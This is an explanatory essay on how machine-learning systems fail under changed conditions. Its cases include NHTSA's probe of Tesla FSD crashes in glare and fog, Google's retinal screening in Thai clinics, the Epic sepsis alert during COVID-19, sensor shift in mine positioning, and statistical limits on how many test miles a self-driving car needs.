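On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla cars that had crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged after entering areas of reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four such crashes, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. At that stage NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

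On 18 March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the agency's preliminary evaluation, and a second NHTSA paper with the same title and date opened an engineering analysis. The number of crashes had risen from four to nine, while the number of deaths remained at one. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. The investigation now covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, partly because NHTSA had added newer model years. That figure counts cars with FSD, and NHTSA has not found that all of them share a fault.

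By March the agency had also narrowed the alleged defect to a failure of what it calls Tesla's degradation detection system. Tesla developed this system when it began to phase out radar. The system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer support safe driving and to give the driver an appropriate warning. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

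The driving software did not respond properly to something in the road, and the monitoring software did not warn the driver in time that this might happen. The second failure matters because Tesla's safety case for FSD depends on a driver who can step in. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 110 km/h the car travels about 92 metres in that time. In the fog from the earlier example, a stationary car at that distance keeps only 16% of its contrast, and the driving software may not yet have detected it. A useful warning therefore has to respond to the fog itself, because the software can't warn the driver about a car it hasn't detected.

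### The update and the three incidents

On 27 June 2024, Tesla sent NHTSA its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been on the cars at the time.

"Affected" is a weak word here, since an earlier alert might have prevented a crash, reduced its speed or made no difference to a driver who was looking elsewhere. Even if it meant "prevented", six of the nine incidents would remain. The update also had an advantage that a new system on the road would lack. NHTSA records that Tesla made updates in response to known crashes, and Tesla then assessed this one against crashes from the same investigation. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls three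 out of nine a failing grade.

That verdict goes further than the evidence. The nine incidents are all crashes, so they leave out every occasion on which the system warned a driver in time. Even a detector that worked in 99% of glare would produce a list of failures like this one. Estimating how often it fails would require the number of times FSD met such conditions, which none of the NHTSA papers gives. The three-in-nine result does show that the update does not cover the known ways of failing. NHTSA raised the same concern about both the original and the updated system.

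The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla described limitations in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Such limitations also make it harder for a manufacturer to find the conditions that its crashes have in common.

### Tesla's position

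Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended removing radar on safety grounds. Electrek (2026) quotes his argument that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, and that a car with cameras alone is more likely to be safe than one with both. In another post, reproduced by Jalopnik, he argues that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cars should be able to drive with cameras and artificial ones.

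There is something to the first point. Two sensors can disagree, and a radar that often reports obstacles where there are none can cause needless braking or teach the software to ignore it. But an average gain is compatible with a loss in the conditions where the cameras are weakest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing radar lowers the rate of missed obstacles in clear conditions from 0.10% to 0.08% and raises it in fog and glare from 1% to 3%. If fog and glare make up 0.5% of encounters, the overall miss rate falls:

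with radar: 0.995 × 0.10% + 0.005 × 1% ≈ 0.105%

without radar: 0.995 × 0.08% + 0.005 × 3% ≈ 0.095%.

If fog and glare make up 2% of encounters, the overall miss rate rises from about 0.118% to 0.138%. The two designs have the same miss rate when fog and glare account for about 1% of encounters. Musk's claim could therefore be true for the fleet as a whole but false for someone who commutes into the sunrise. Testing the claim would require miss rates for each condition, with and without radar.

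The comparison with human eyes shows at most that driving with cameras is possible in principle. Human drivers also crash in fog and glare, but they can lower a visor or slow down when they notice that they cannot see well. The degradation detection system is meant to give the car this ability to notice poor visibility. Electrek's writer says he pointed Musk to high-resolution radars that already existed, and that Musk did not respond to that part of the exchange. Better radar would weaken the argument about noise, but it is unknown whether it would have changed any of the nine crashes.

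On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also described a breakthrough it calls "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If the name means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, this could help considerably. Ordinary processing compresses or clips very bright values, and the raw readings may preserve differences that the picture has lost. It would not help when the light is brighter than the sensor can measure, and it would do little in fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the related update or which vehicles had it.

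Tesla's public claims have gone well beyond the one about glare. NHTSA has collected posts in which Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that active supervision is required, but a driver who has read only the posts could reasonably conclude that fog is among the conditions in which the car needs the least help.

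NHTSA had already raised a related concern in 2025, when Tanya Topka, the director of its Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about public statements that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, Topka's office sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is the most detailed public document in the case. It consists mainly of questions, so it is better evidence of what the agency considers important than of how FSD works.

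The letter calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common during vehicle operation". It excludes ordinary darkness and rain from the investigation's definition of reduced visibility. NHTSA reasons that headlights can deal with darkness and wipers with rain, and that a camera can adjust its exposure to some light sources. The definition covers conditions that the car cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Darkness may still be a problem for the same cameras. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a Turkish newspaper report from October 2026, reports that Musk named low-contrast animals in poor light as the biggest obstacle to driving at night, particularly small, dark ones on grey asphalt.

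NHTSA asks Tesla which reduced-visibility conditions diminish the system's ability to project a path, which ones the system detects while staying engaged, and which ones make it hand control back to the driver. It also asks which conditions the system cannot detect at all. Tesla cannot answer that last question from the system's own alerts, because an undetected condition produces none. It would need to compare the alerts with an outside record of visibility, such as people's review of the video, weather data or a test on a closed track.

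NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and in clear, well-lit conditions. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ and on what basis. NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to issue an alert and to disengage. Added together, these delays would show how much time a driver gets. The agency is also seeking monthly mileage for each driving mode since July 2024, which would allow at least a rough estimate of crash rates.

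NHTSA pays particular attention to a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks what led to that decision and what tests Tesla made of its effect on drivers. A company might have a good reason to soften an alert, for instance if it sounded so often that drivers ignored it, but a driver who is looking away from the screen will notice a chime and miss a change of colour. NHTSA also asks whether updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real hazards.

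### "Radar Saves Us"

The request that drew the most press attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already given NHTSA in an earlier response. The agency now wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

The document's content is not public, as Electrek acknowledges, and the title is weak evidence of it. Electrek argues that the title alone reveals the content's general shape, but engineers give documents ironic titles, and the text could describe a single incident, a rejected proposal or a comparison that no longer applies. NHTSA's description is stronger evidence because the agency has the document. The agency says it appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of relying on cameras alone.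 This suggests that people at Tesla had considered those limitations in writing. It does not establish when they did so, how serious they judged the problem to be or whether they expected crashes of the kind that followed.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The answers on detection distances, unrecognized conditions and training data were still due on 12 August.

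None of these NHTSA documents contains a finding that FSD has a defect. Digital Trends' October 2026 overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, lists the investigation without an outcome. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether the agency should force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

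### Sensor limits or covariate shift?

The NHTSA papers do not describe the data on which Tesla trained its system, so they do not establish that the Tesla crashes were a case of covariate shift, with a network trained in clear weather and then exposed to glare. At least three explanations fit the reported facts.

- The cameras may have lost the information. If the sun saturates the sensor or dust hides the car ahead, no amount of training on similar images will recover it. The remedy would be another sensor, a better camera or a lower speed.
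- The information may have been in the images, but the network may have learned too little from images of that kind to use it. This is covariate shift in the sense that matters to a developer, and more data from the new conditions should help.
- The network may have had plenty of such images and still have performed badly because of a design choice, such as a threshold that Tesla raised to avoid false braking. Then the problem need not involve any difference between training and use.

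Tesla's fleet drives so much that its cameras have probably recorded nearly every common condition, including glare and fog. One of the posts in NHTSA's letter puts the distance at half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That conclusion does not follow, because a recording helps in training only if a person or program selects it and labels it correctly. Glare makes this harder because an image in which it hides the car ahead looks much like an image of an empty road. The labelling limitations that Tesla described to NHTSA concerned crashes rather than training images, but they show that a company can record an event without being able to find it later.

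One way to separate the first explanation from the others is to show people the camera's recordings. If they can see the vehicle ahead in a frame where FSD did not detect it, the information was in the image. If nobody can, the problem was the sensor or the air in front of it. NHTSA has requested video from the crashes, both with and without the software's annotations, so it may be able to make this comparison. The phrase "lost track of" means that FSD had detected some of the vehicles before they disappeared from view, when a human driver would know they were still there.

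NHTSA also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust appear in the training, validation and test sets for two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants counts of their correct detections, false alarms and misses as well. Both seem to be monitoring components. Complete answers would show whether Tesla prepared its detector for the conditions in the crashes, but might not cover the data for the network that finds cars and pedestrians. If the detector's training set had too few examples of glare, covariate shift would be a good explanation for the late warnings, but the missed vehicles would remain unexplained.

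NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe's thresholds because of photon counting. If photon counting works as Tesla claims and lets the driving network cope with moderate glare, Tesla would have reason to make the failsafe's detector less sensitive, so that it stops interrupting drivers unnecessarily. But if photon counting helps less with dust than with glare, the less sensitive detector could miss cases that the old one would have caught.

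### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A medical system that Google tested in Thailand also faced poor lighting, but its monitor worked in almost the opposite way. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photograph the backs of patients' eyes and normally send the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a wait of up to ten weeks. Google's system assesses each photograph on the spot.

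*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses used the system in eleven clinics, based on observations and interviews. A good photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In the other nine, nurses worked in lit rooms, and the photographs were more likely to come out dark or blurred.

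The system checked each photograph's quality before giving a result. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. The designers deliberately set a high standard, so the system rejected images with some blur or a dark patch even if it could have made a confident prediction from them. Room lighting was one of several causes of poor images, so the 21% does not measure the effect of lighting alone.

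A safety engineer would consider this a success, because the system detected that its inputs had shifted away from the clean photographs it needed and did not guess. It was a considerable nuisance for the clinic, though. Nurses retook photographs, sometimes repeatedly, while other patients waited, and they were frustrated when the system rejected an image they believed they could read themselves. The study's protocol required a patient without a usable image to see a specialist at another facility, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone whose eyes were healthy. For that reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections, which were unrelated to the model's inputs, added to the delays.

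The rejections also mean that an accuracy figure covers only the images that the system read. If a system rejects 21% of 1,000 images and is right on about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for about 750 images, a wrong one for about 40 and none for 210. A report that mentioned only the 95% would leave out the rejections, which were the most common problem that the nurses had with the system.

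The same screening system later performed well in a much larger study. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed its use with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 93.5% for retina specialists who read the photographs. It identified 91.4% of the patients who had the condition, while the specialists identified 84.8%. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for further care, including people with unusable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with retinopathy.

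The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. The larger one measured how well the system detected disease under working conditions, and found that it did about as well as specialists or better. Beede and colleagues studied what it took to get a photograph into the system and what happened when that failed. The larger study enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, which overlaps with the fieldwork in the eleven clinics, so its results do not show that the lighting problem had already been solved. Neither study varied only the lighting, so neither shows how accuracy would change in a darker or brighter room.

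The clinics could use a stricter quality check than a car on a motorway can, because they have time to deal with rejected images. A nurse can dim the lights and try again, or the patient can see a specialist next week. A car that rejects its camera images at 110 km/h still has to do something in the next few seconds, and its driver may be looking at a phone. Even in the clinics, the right strictness depends on how often the system would misread the images it now rejects. To measure that, specialists would need to grade those images so their answers could be compared with the system's.

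## What happens when patients, hospitals or instruments change?

A nurse can see that a photograph of a retina is too dark, but she is less likely to notice that a new scanner renders tissue slightly differently or that this year's patients differ from last year's. Tested models often do worse after such changes too. These shifts are harder to classify than a change in lighting because a new hospital or disease usually changes several things at once, some of which alter P(Y|X).

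### New hospitals

In external validation, researchers run a finished model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviews 83 such studies, covering 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Performance was lower on the outside data for 81% of the algorithms, and for about a quarter it fell by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

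The usual measure on that scale is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sick patients whom the model flags against the share of healthy patients whom it flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. If s(X) is the model's score for a patient, and ties count as half, the area under the curve equals

AUC = P( s(X_sick) > s(X_healthy) ),

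the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the model puts twice as many of these pairs in the wrong order.

The AUC compares one sick patient with one healthy one, so it does not depend on how common the disease is, and pure label shift would leave it unchanged. A real fall in AUC therefore means that the images of sick or healthy patients look different at the new hospital, or that the two hospitals decide differently who counts as sick. A different scanner is the obvious candidate for covariate shift. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol were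 tested on scans from another, their AUC fell by 0.05 on average. The scanner alone may not explain this fall, because centres with different equipment may also treat different patients.

Some of the fall in these comparisons may not be caused by a shift. A developer who tries many models and reports the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck, so that model would probably do a little worse even on new patients from the original hospital. The external data can also be too easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes the reviewers' finding that one external set of breast ultrasound images contained "very straightforward examples".

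*Radiology artificial intelligence*, another systematic review, shows the spread more clearly. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, and results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The fall was 10% or less in 78% of them. The typical loss is moderate, but a hospital cannot tell from the average whether the system it has bought will lose much more.

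### Skin lesions from a different collection

In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) held a contest for algorithms that diagnose skin lesions from dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that reduces surface reflections. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on images from HAM10000, a collection used in an earlier benchmark, but 58.8% on images from BCN20000, which was meant to be closer to clinical practice. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses, so a rare cancer counts as much as a common mole.

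According to *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, the contest's training set also contained images from both collections, which differed in resolution and preparation. The gap therefore does not simply reflect the difference between familiar and new images. Some of it may exist because the second collection is harder for any algorithm. Still, a developer who had tested only on the first collection would have had a very poor estimate of performance on the second.

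The test set also included an "unknown" category for diagnoses that were absent from training. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter, were in this category. This part of the problem is not covariate shift, because the correct label did not exist in the training data. The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, which Combalia and colleagues point out would lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

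A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap the missing diagnoses could explain. Suppose that the 58.8% is an average over nine categories, eight from training and one unknown, and that the algorithm got every unknown image wrong. Its average over the other eight would be

58.8% × 9/8 ≈ 66.2%.

That is still almost 16 percentage points below 82.0%. On these assumptions, the unknown category directly accounts for about 7 of the 23 points. (ISIC's leaderboard gives the winning entry 63.6%, which is its score on the whole test set.)

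Balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis the same weight, so a change in how common the known diagnoses were cannot explain the other 16 points. Unless the two scores average over different diagnoses, the images within at least some diagnoses must have been harder to classify. Unusual lesions, awkward parts of the body and unfamiliar cameras would all count as covariate shift if doctors in both places would have given the same image the same label, which is uncertain for borderline lesions.

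### The sepsis alert and COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save the patient when bacteria are the cause, which is why many American hospitals use an automatic sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a medical-record software company. The alert estimates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alert off in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

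Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given a patient's readings X. If 200 of 1,000 patients with the same temperature, heart rate and blood results have bacterial sepsis, the correct risk for those readings is 20%. Adding 1,000 COVID-19 patients with the same readings but no bacterial infection lowers the correct risk to 10%. This is not label shift, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, because many more of the patients without sepsis now have a fever.

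The rise in alerts, however, is not evidence of concept shift. The alert fires when the model's score f(x) exceeds a threshold t, so the share of patients who trigger it is

P_use( f(X) > t ),

which contains no Y. If the inputs had stayed the same and only their meaning had changed, the number of alerts would not have moved. The 43% rise therefore shows that the inputs changed, and leaves open whether a given set of readings still carried the same risk.

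The staff could not tell from the alert count alone why alerts had increased. More patients might have been developing sepsis, in which case the alert was working correctly and the hospital needed more nurses to respond. But if most of the new alerts came from patients who had COVID-19 but not sepsis, the hospital would have been right to turn the alert off or raise its threshold. The increase could also have come from a mixture of the two.

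Doctors had to find out which of the flagged patients had bacterial sepsis, which takes time even in a normal year. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) studied a sepsis system in which the diagnoses needed to check a prediction typically arrived 3 to 14 days after the prediction. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 tests were also scarce and slow. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so whether an alert for such a patient was a false alarm depended on whether the hospital wanted to find everyone with sepsis or only those who needed antibiotics.

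If the model's inputs had included a reliable COVID-19 test result, they would have separated the two groups of patients. But the model would have had no training examples with a positive result, so it couldn't have used the test until somebody collected new data.

### New phones in old mines

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested changes of device, person and time more systematically than most clinical studies can. They trained neural networks to locate a person in a mine from the magnetic field alone, since satellite navigation does not work underground. Ore in the rock slightly distorts the Earth's field, so a phone's magnetometer records a characteristic pattern as its owner walks past.

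In a historic silver mine in Germany, two people carried three phones fixed in one bracket past numbered markers. The network had to identify the section of the mine and, for nearly all the markers, the direction of travel, which gave 95 possible answers. Platte and colleagues compared 112 network configurations under three ways of splitting the data. They measured precision, the share of the network's predictions for each location that were correct, averaged over all locations.

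| Data held out for testing | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random stretches from the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 |
| A person absent from training, with a phone also absent from training | 0.532 |

The first figure, 0.992, overstates performance even on familiar phones. The networks read the recordings in overlapping windows of up to 14 seconds. At 14 seconds, with a new window starting every fiftieth of a second, neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their readings, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. The drop from 0.992 to 0.797 therefore reflects both the loss of these near-copies and the effect of a new phone.

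The random split was also a bad way to choose a network. Excluding 16 configurations that barely worked, a configuration's rank on the random split had almost no correlation with its rank on a new phone or a new person. Extra inputs describing the phone's tilt and rotation improved results on the random split but mostly worsened them on new phones or people. In a second mine, they raised one type of network's precision by 0.010 on the random split and lowered it by 0.202 on a held-out phone. One plausible reason is that a phone's tilt helps identify a particular recording, which is useful only if the test data come from that recording.

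Replacing a sensor may not strictly be covariate shift, because it can change the correct answer for a given input, as happened when a Fahrenheit system received temperatures in Celsius. The magnetic anomalies range from about −0.7 to 1.2 microtesla, and the phones' errors can reach 0.45. If a new phone reads 0.3 too high, a place with an anomaly of 0.2 produces a reading of 0.5, which on the old phone indicated a different place. A network that used only changes in the field along the walk would be unaffected by a constant offset, but not by a difference in sensitivity or noise.

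Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months after the original recordings and tested the unchanged networks on new ones. They recorded with an iPhone 16 Pro, which had not been on the market when they collected the training data. The person carrying it was the one whose recordings had been held out in the hardest of the earlier tests. For the best type of network, median precision fell from 0.656 in that earlier test to 0.187.

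Half of that loss comes from the way of counting. Only 42 of the 95 answers were still possible, because part of the mine was closed to the researchers, and every missing location counts as zero in the average. Precision over the 42 remaining locations was 0.422, and

0.422 × 42/95 ≈ 0.187.

The remaining loss, from 0.656 to 0.422, is about 23 points. Somebody had removed the markers since the first visit, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, so a correct answer near an old boundary could count as wrong. Accepting answers in a neighbouring section raises precision to 0.636, but this would also help a guesser. Platte and colleagues therefore treat 23 points as an upper limit on the effect of real changes in the magnetic patterns. The figure also includes the new phone's errors and any drift in the Earth's field, and the test consisted of only two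 walks. It measures the combined effect of several changes across recordings nearly three years apart, not the effect of ageing alone.

The networks still reached 0.422, almost 18 times what guessing would achieve. But they placed 18% of their answers in parts of the mine that the walker never entered, and somebody lost underground could not tell which answers those were.

### Four clinical systems after validation

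The sepsis and mining cases involved an obvious change. Kopanitsa tracked four clinical systems through 18 to 24 months of routine use at a large healthcare organization, with no pandemic or change of equipment as the starting point. The systems predict deterioration in hospital patients (A), sepsis (B), a diagnosis in specialist clinics (C) and bad outcomes within 30 days of a scan (D). Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use during the study.

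Besides the AUC, Kopanitsa measured calibration, which is whether predicted risks match what happens. The calibration slope b comes from fitting

log-odds of the outcome = a + b · (predicted log-odds).

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With b = 0.71, if the model gives one patient nine times the odds of another, the real odds differ by a factor of 9^0.71, or a little under five. The model can still rank the two patients correctly, so its AUC need not fall.

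| System | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration of systems A and B clearly worsened within six months, while their AUC hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. System C's ranking stayed about the same throughout, and its small decline is within the uncertainty of the estimates.

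The loss of calibration was only weakly related to changes in patients' demographics (standardized coefficients of −0.03 to −0.06) and much more strongly related to missing inputs (−0.21 to −0.42). In A and B, the inputs that were increasingly missing were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

Kopanitsa sorts the possible causes into time, population and workflow, but these categories do not separate covariate shift from concept shift. An increase in blank fields changes P(X) and can also change P(Y|X). If a blank laboratory result used to mean that the doctor saw no reason for the test, but now often means that the laboratory is slow, a blank no longer suggests a healthy patient.

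The systems' own success may also have lowered the calibration slope. Suppose that A gives 100 patients a 40% risk of needing intensive care, and that staff respond to the warning and keep ten of them out of it. The observed rate is then 30%, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk for the patients it helped. This would be consistent with the slope falling furthest in A, which feeds a list of patients for escalation, and B, which sends alerts. But missing inputs also increased most in those two systems, so the pattern does not favour one explanation over the other. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but did not model it.

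### How strong is the evidence?

Most of these results come from researchers who looked back at stored data. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of skin-lesion algorithms in which only 3 of 53 studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned the test before following new patients. A prospective study can still leave out conditions that matter. The PROVE-AI study prospectively tested the top algorithm from ISIC's 2020 contest, but Pham and colleagues note that 96% of its participants were White, so it can show little about how the algorithm performs on dark skin.

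It is unclear which way selective reporting distorts the results. A company may not report that its product failed at a second hospital, which would make the published record too favourable. But independent researchers are more likely to write up a dramatic failure than a year without problems. Many developers never test on outside data. Only nine of the 29 studies reviewed in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* used independent outside data.

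The nine studies that tested on outside data had a pooled sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the model detects) of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the studies that tested only internally. But the review's prediction interval for the sensitivity in a further study on outside data runs from 0.32 to 0.99, so the average is little help to somebody choosing a particular system. The two groups also contain different models, so the comparison does not show how any one model's performance changes between its original data and new data.

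*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists models that were tested on both their original data and new data. One that reads brain scans had an accuracy of 96.4% on its original data and 98.2% on scans from a hospital in Jammu. A speech model's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside recordings. The balanced accuracy of another model, which the review lists under movement and handwriting, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when the researchers held out one language at a time. Like the brain-scan model, the system in the Thai screening programme maintained its performance, at least on the photographs it accepted.

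Harm to patients is the least studied part of the question. Coiera and Liu (2022), in *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, complain that researchers rarely replicate trials of medical AI and that they report little about harm. Kopanitsa did not study patient outcomes, and AUC does not measure them. A fall of 0.1 in AUC may harm nobody if a radiologist reads every scan and catches the model's mistakes, but a loss of calibration that leaves the AUC unchanged can be dangerous if it puts a deteriorating patient's risk score below the threshold for a nurse to check on them.

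## Can failures in new conditions be predicted before deployment?

To predict failures in new conditions, developers need to estimate how likely the system is to meet conditions that testing never included, and how the model will perform in conditions already identified, such as heavy snow. They can use statistics to estimate how often new conditions will occur, as long as future use resembles the tests. How well they can predict performance in an identified condition depends mostly on what data they have from it.

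### How often will something new turn up?

Suppose a car completes n test drives without a failure. If every drive has the same chance p of a failure, independently of the others, the chance of n clean drives is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after 3,000 drives without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The rule also applies to driving conditions. If none of the 3,000 drives encountered a flooded road, the same bound applies to the share of future drives that will encounter one.

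The rule of three covers one kind of event, and somebody has to think of it first. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, covers all the kinds that have not yet appeared. If N₁ kinds of condition occurred exactly once in a log of n drives, then

P(next drive brings an unseen kind) ≈ N₁/n.

If 50 kinds of condition each appear in only one of 10,000 logged drives, the chance that the next drive has an unseen kind is about 0.5%. If any one drive were removed from the log, its kind of condition would be missing from the remaining 9,999 in 50 cases out of 10,000. In a fleet that makes 1,000 drives a day, about five drives should therefore have an unseen kind of condition on the first day. The estimate can't be used to predict what those conditions will be or whether the car will cope with them.

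The result also depends on how finely the log divides conditions. A log that records only "rain" or "no rain" will soon contain many examples of both, so the estimate will be zero. If the log describes every drive in full detail, each drive is unique and the estimate is 100%. A useful log separates conditions that the model handles differently, but the developer may not know which conditions those are.

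Both formulas assume that future drives come from the same distribution as the logged ones. If the 10,000 drives took place between May and September, the 0.5% applies to another summer drive but not to a drive in the first snowfall. The formulas therefore cannot give the probability of a covariate shift. The logged drives may also not be independent, since 200 drives through the same storm are closer to one observation of a storm than to 200.

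### How many test miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their starting point was the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car does no worse takes about

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two more demanding tests.

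| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

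The 11 billion miles would take the same fleet about 500 years. A company with millions of cars on the road can accumulate miles much faster. Tesla's customers drive 275 million miles in under two days, according to the figure in the post that NHTSA quoted to the company. But these miles come after deployment, and a human driver supervises the software, so it might not have completed a crash-free mile safely on its own. A software update may also change the failure rate, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the new version.

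The mileage figures depend on the conditions as well. A participant on a system-safety mailing list calculated that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers. A million miles in dry Arizona suburbs would be weak evidence about crash rates in Boston in February.

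In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a later discussion on the same list, a researcher objects to treating road miles as the only evidence. Nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. After 50 million miles without a death, someone who was initially 90% sure that the car was good should be about 99% sure, while someone who was initially 50% sure should be only about 90% sure. Far fewer than 275 million miles can be useful, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the earlier evidence, which may come from tests in familiar conditions.

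### Rare surprises

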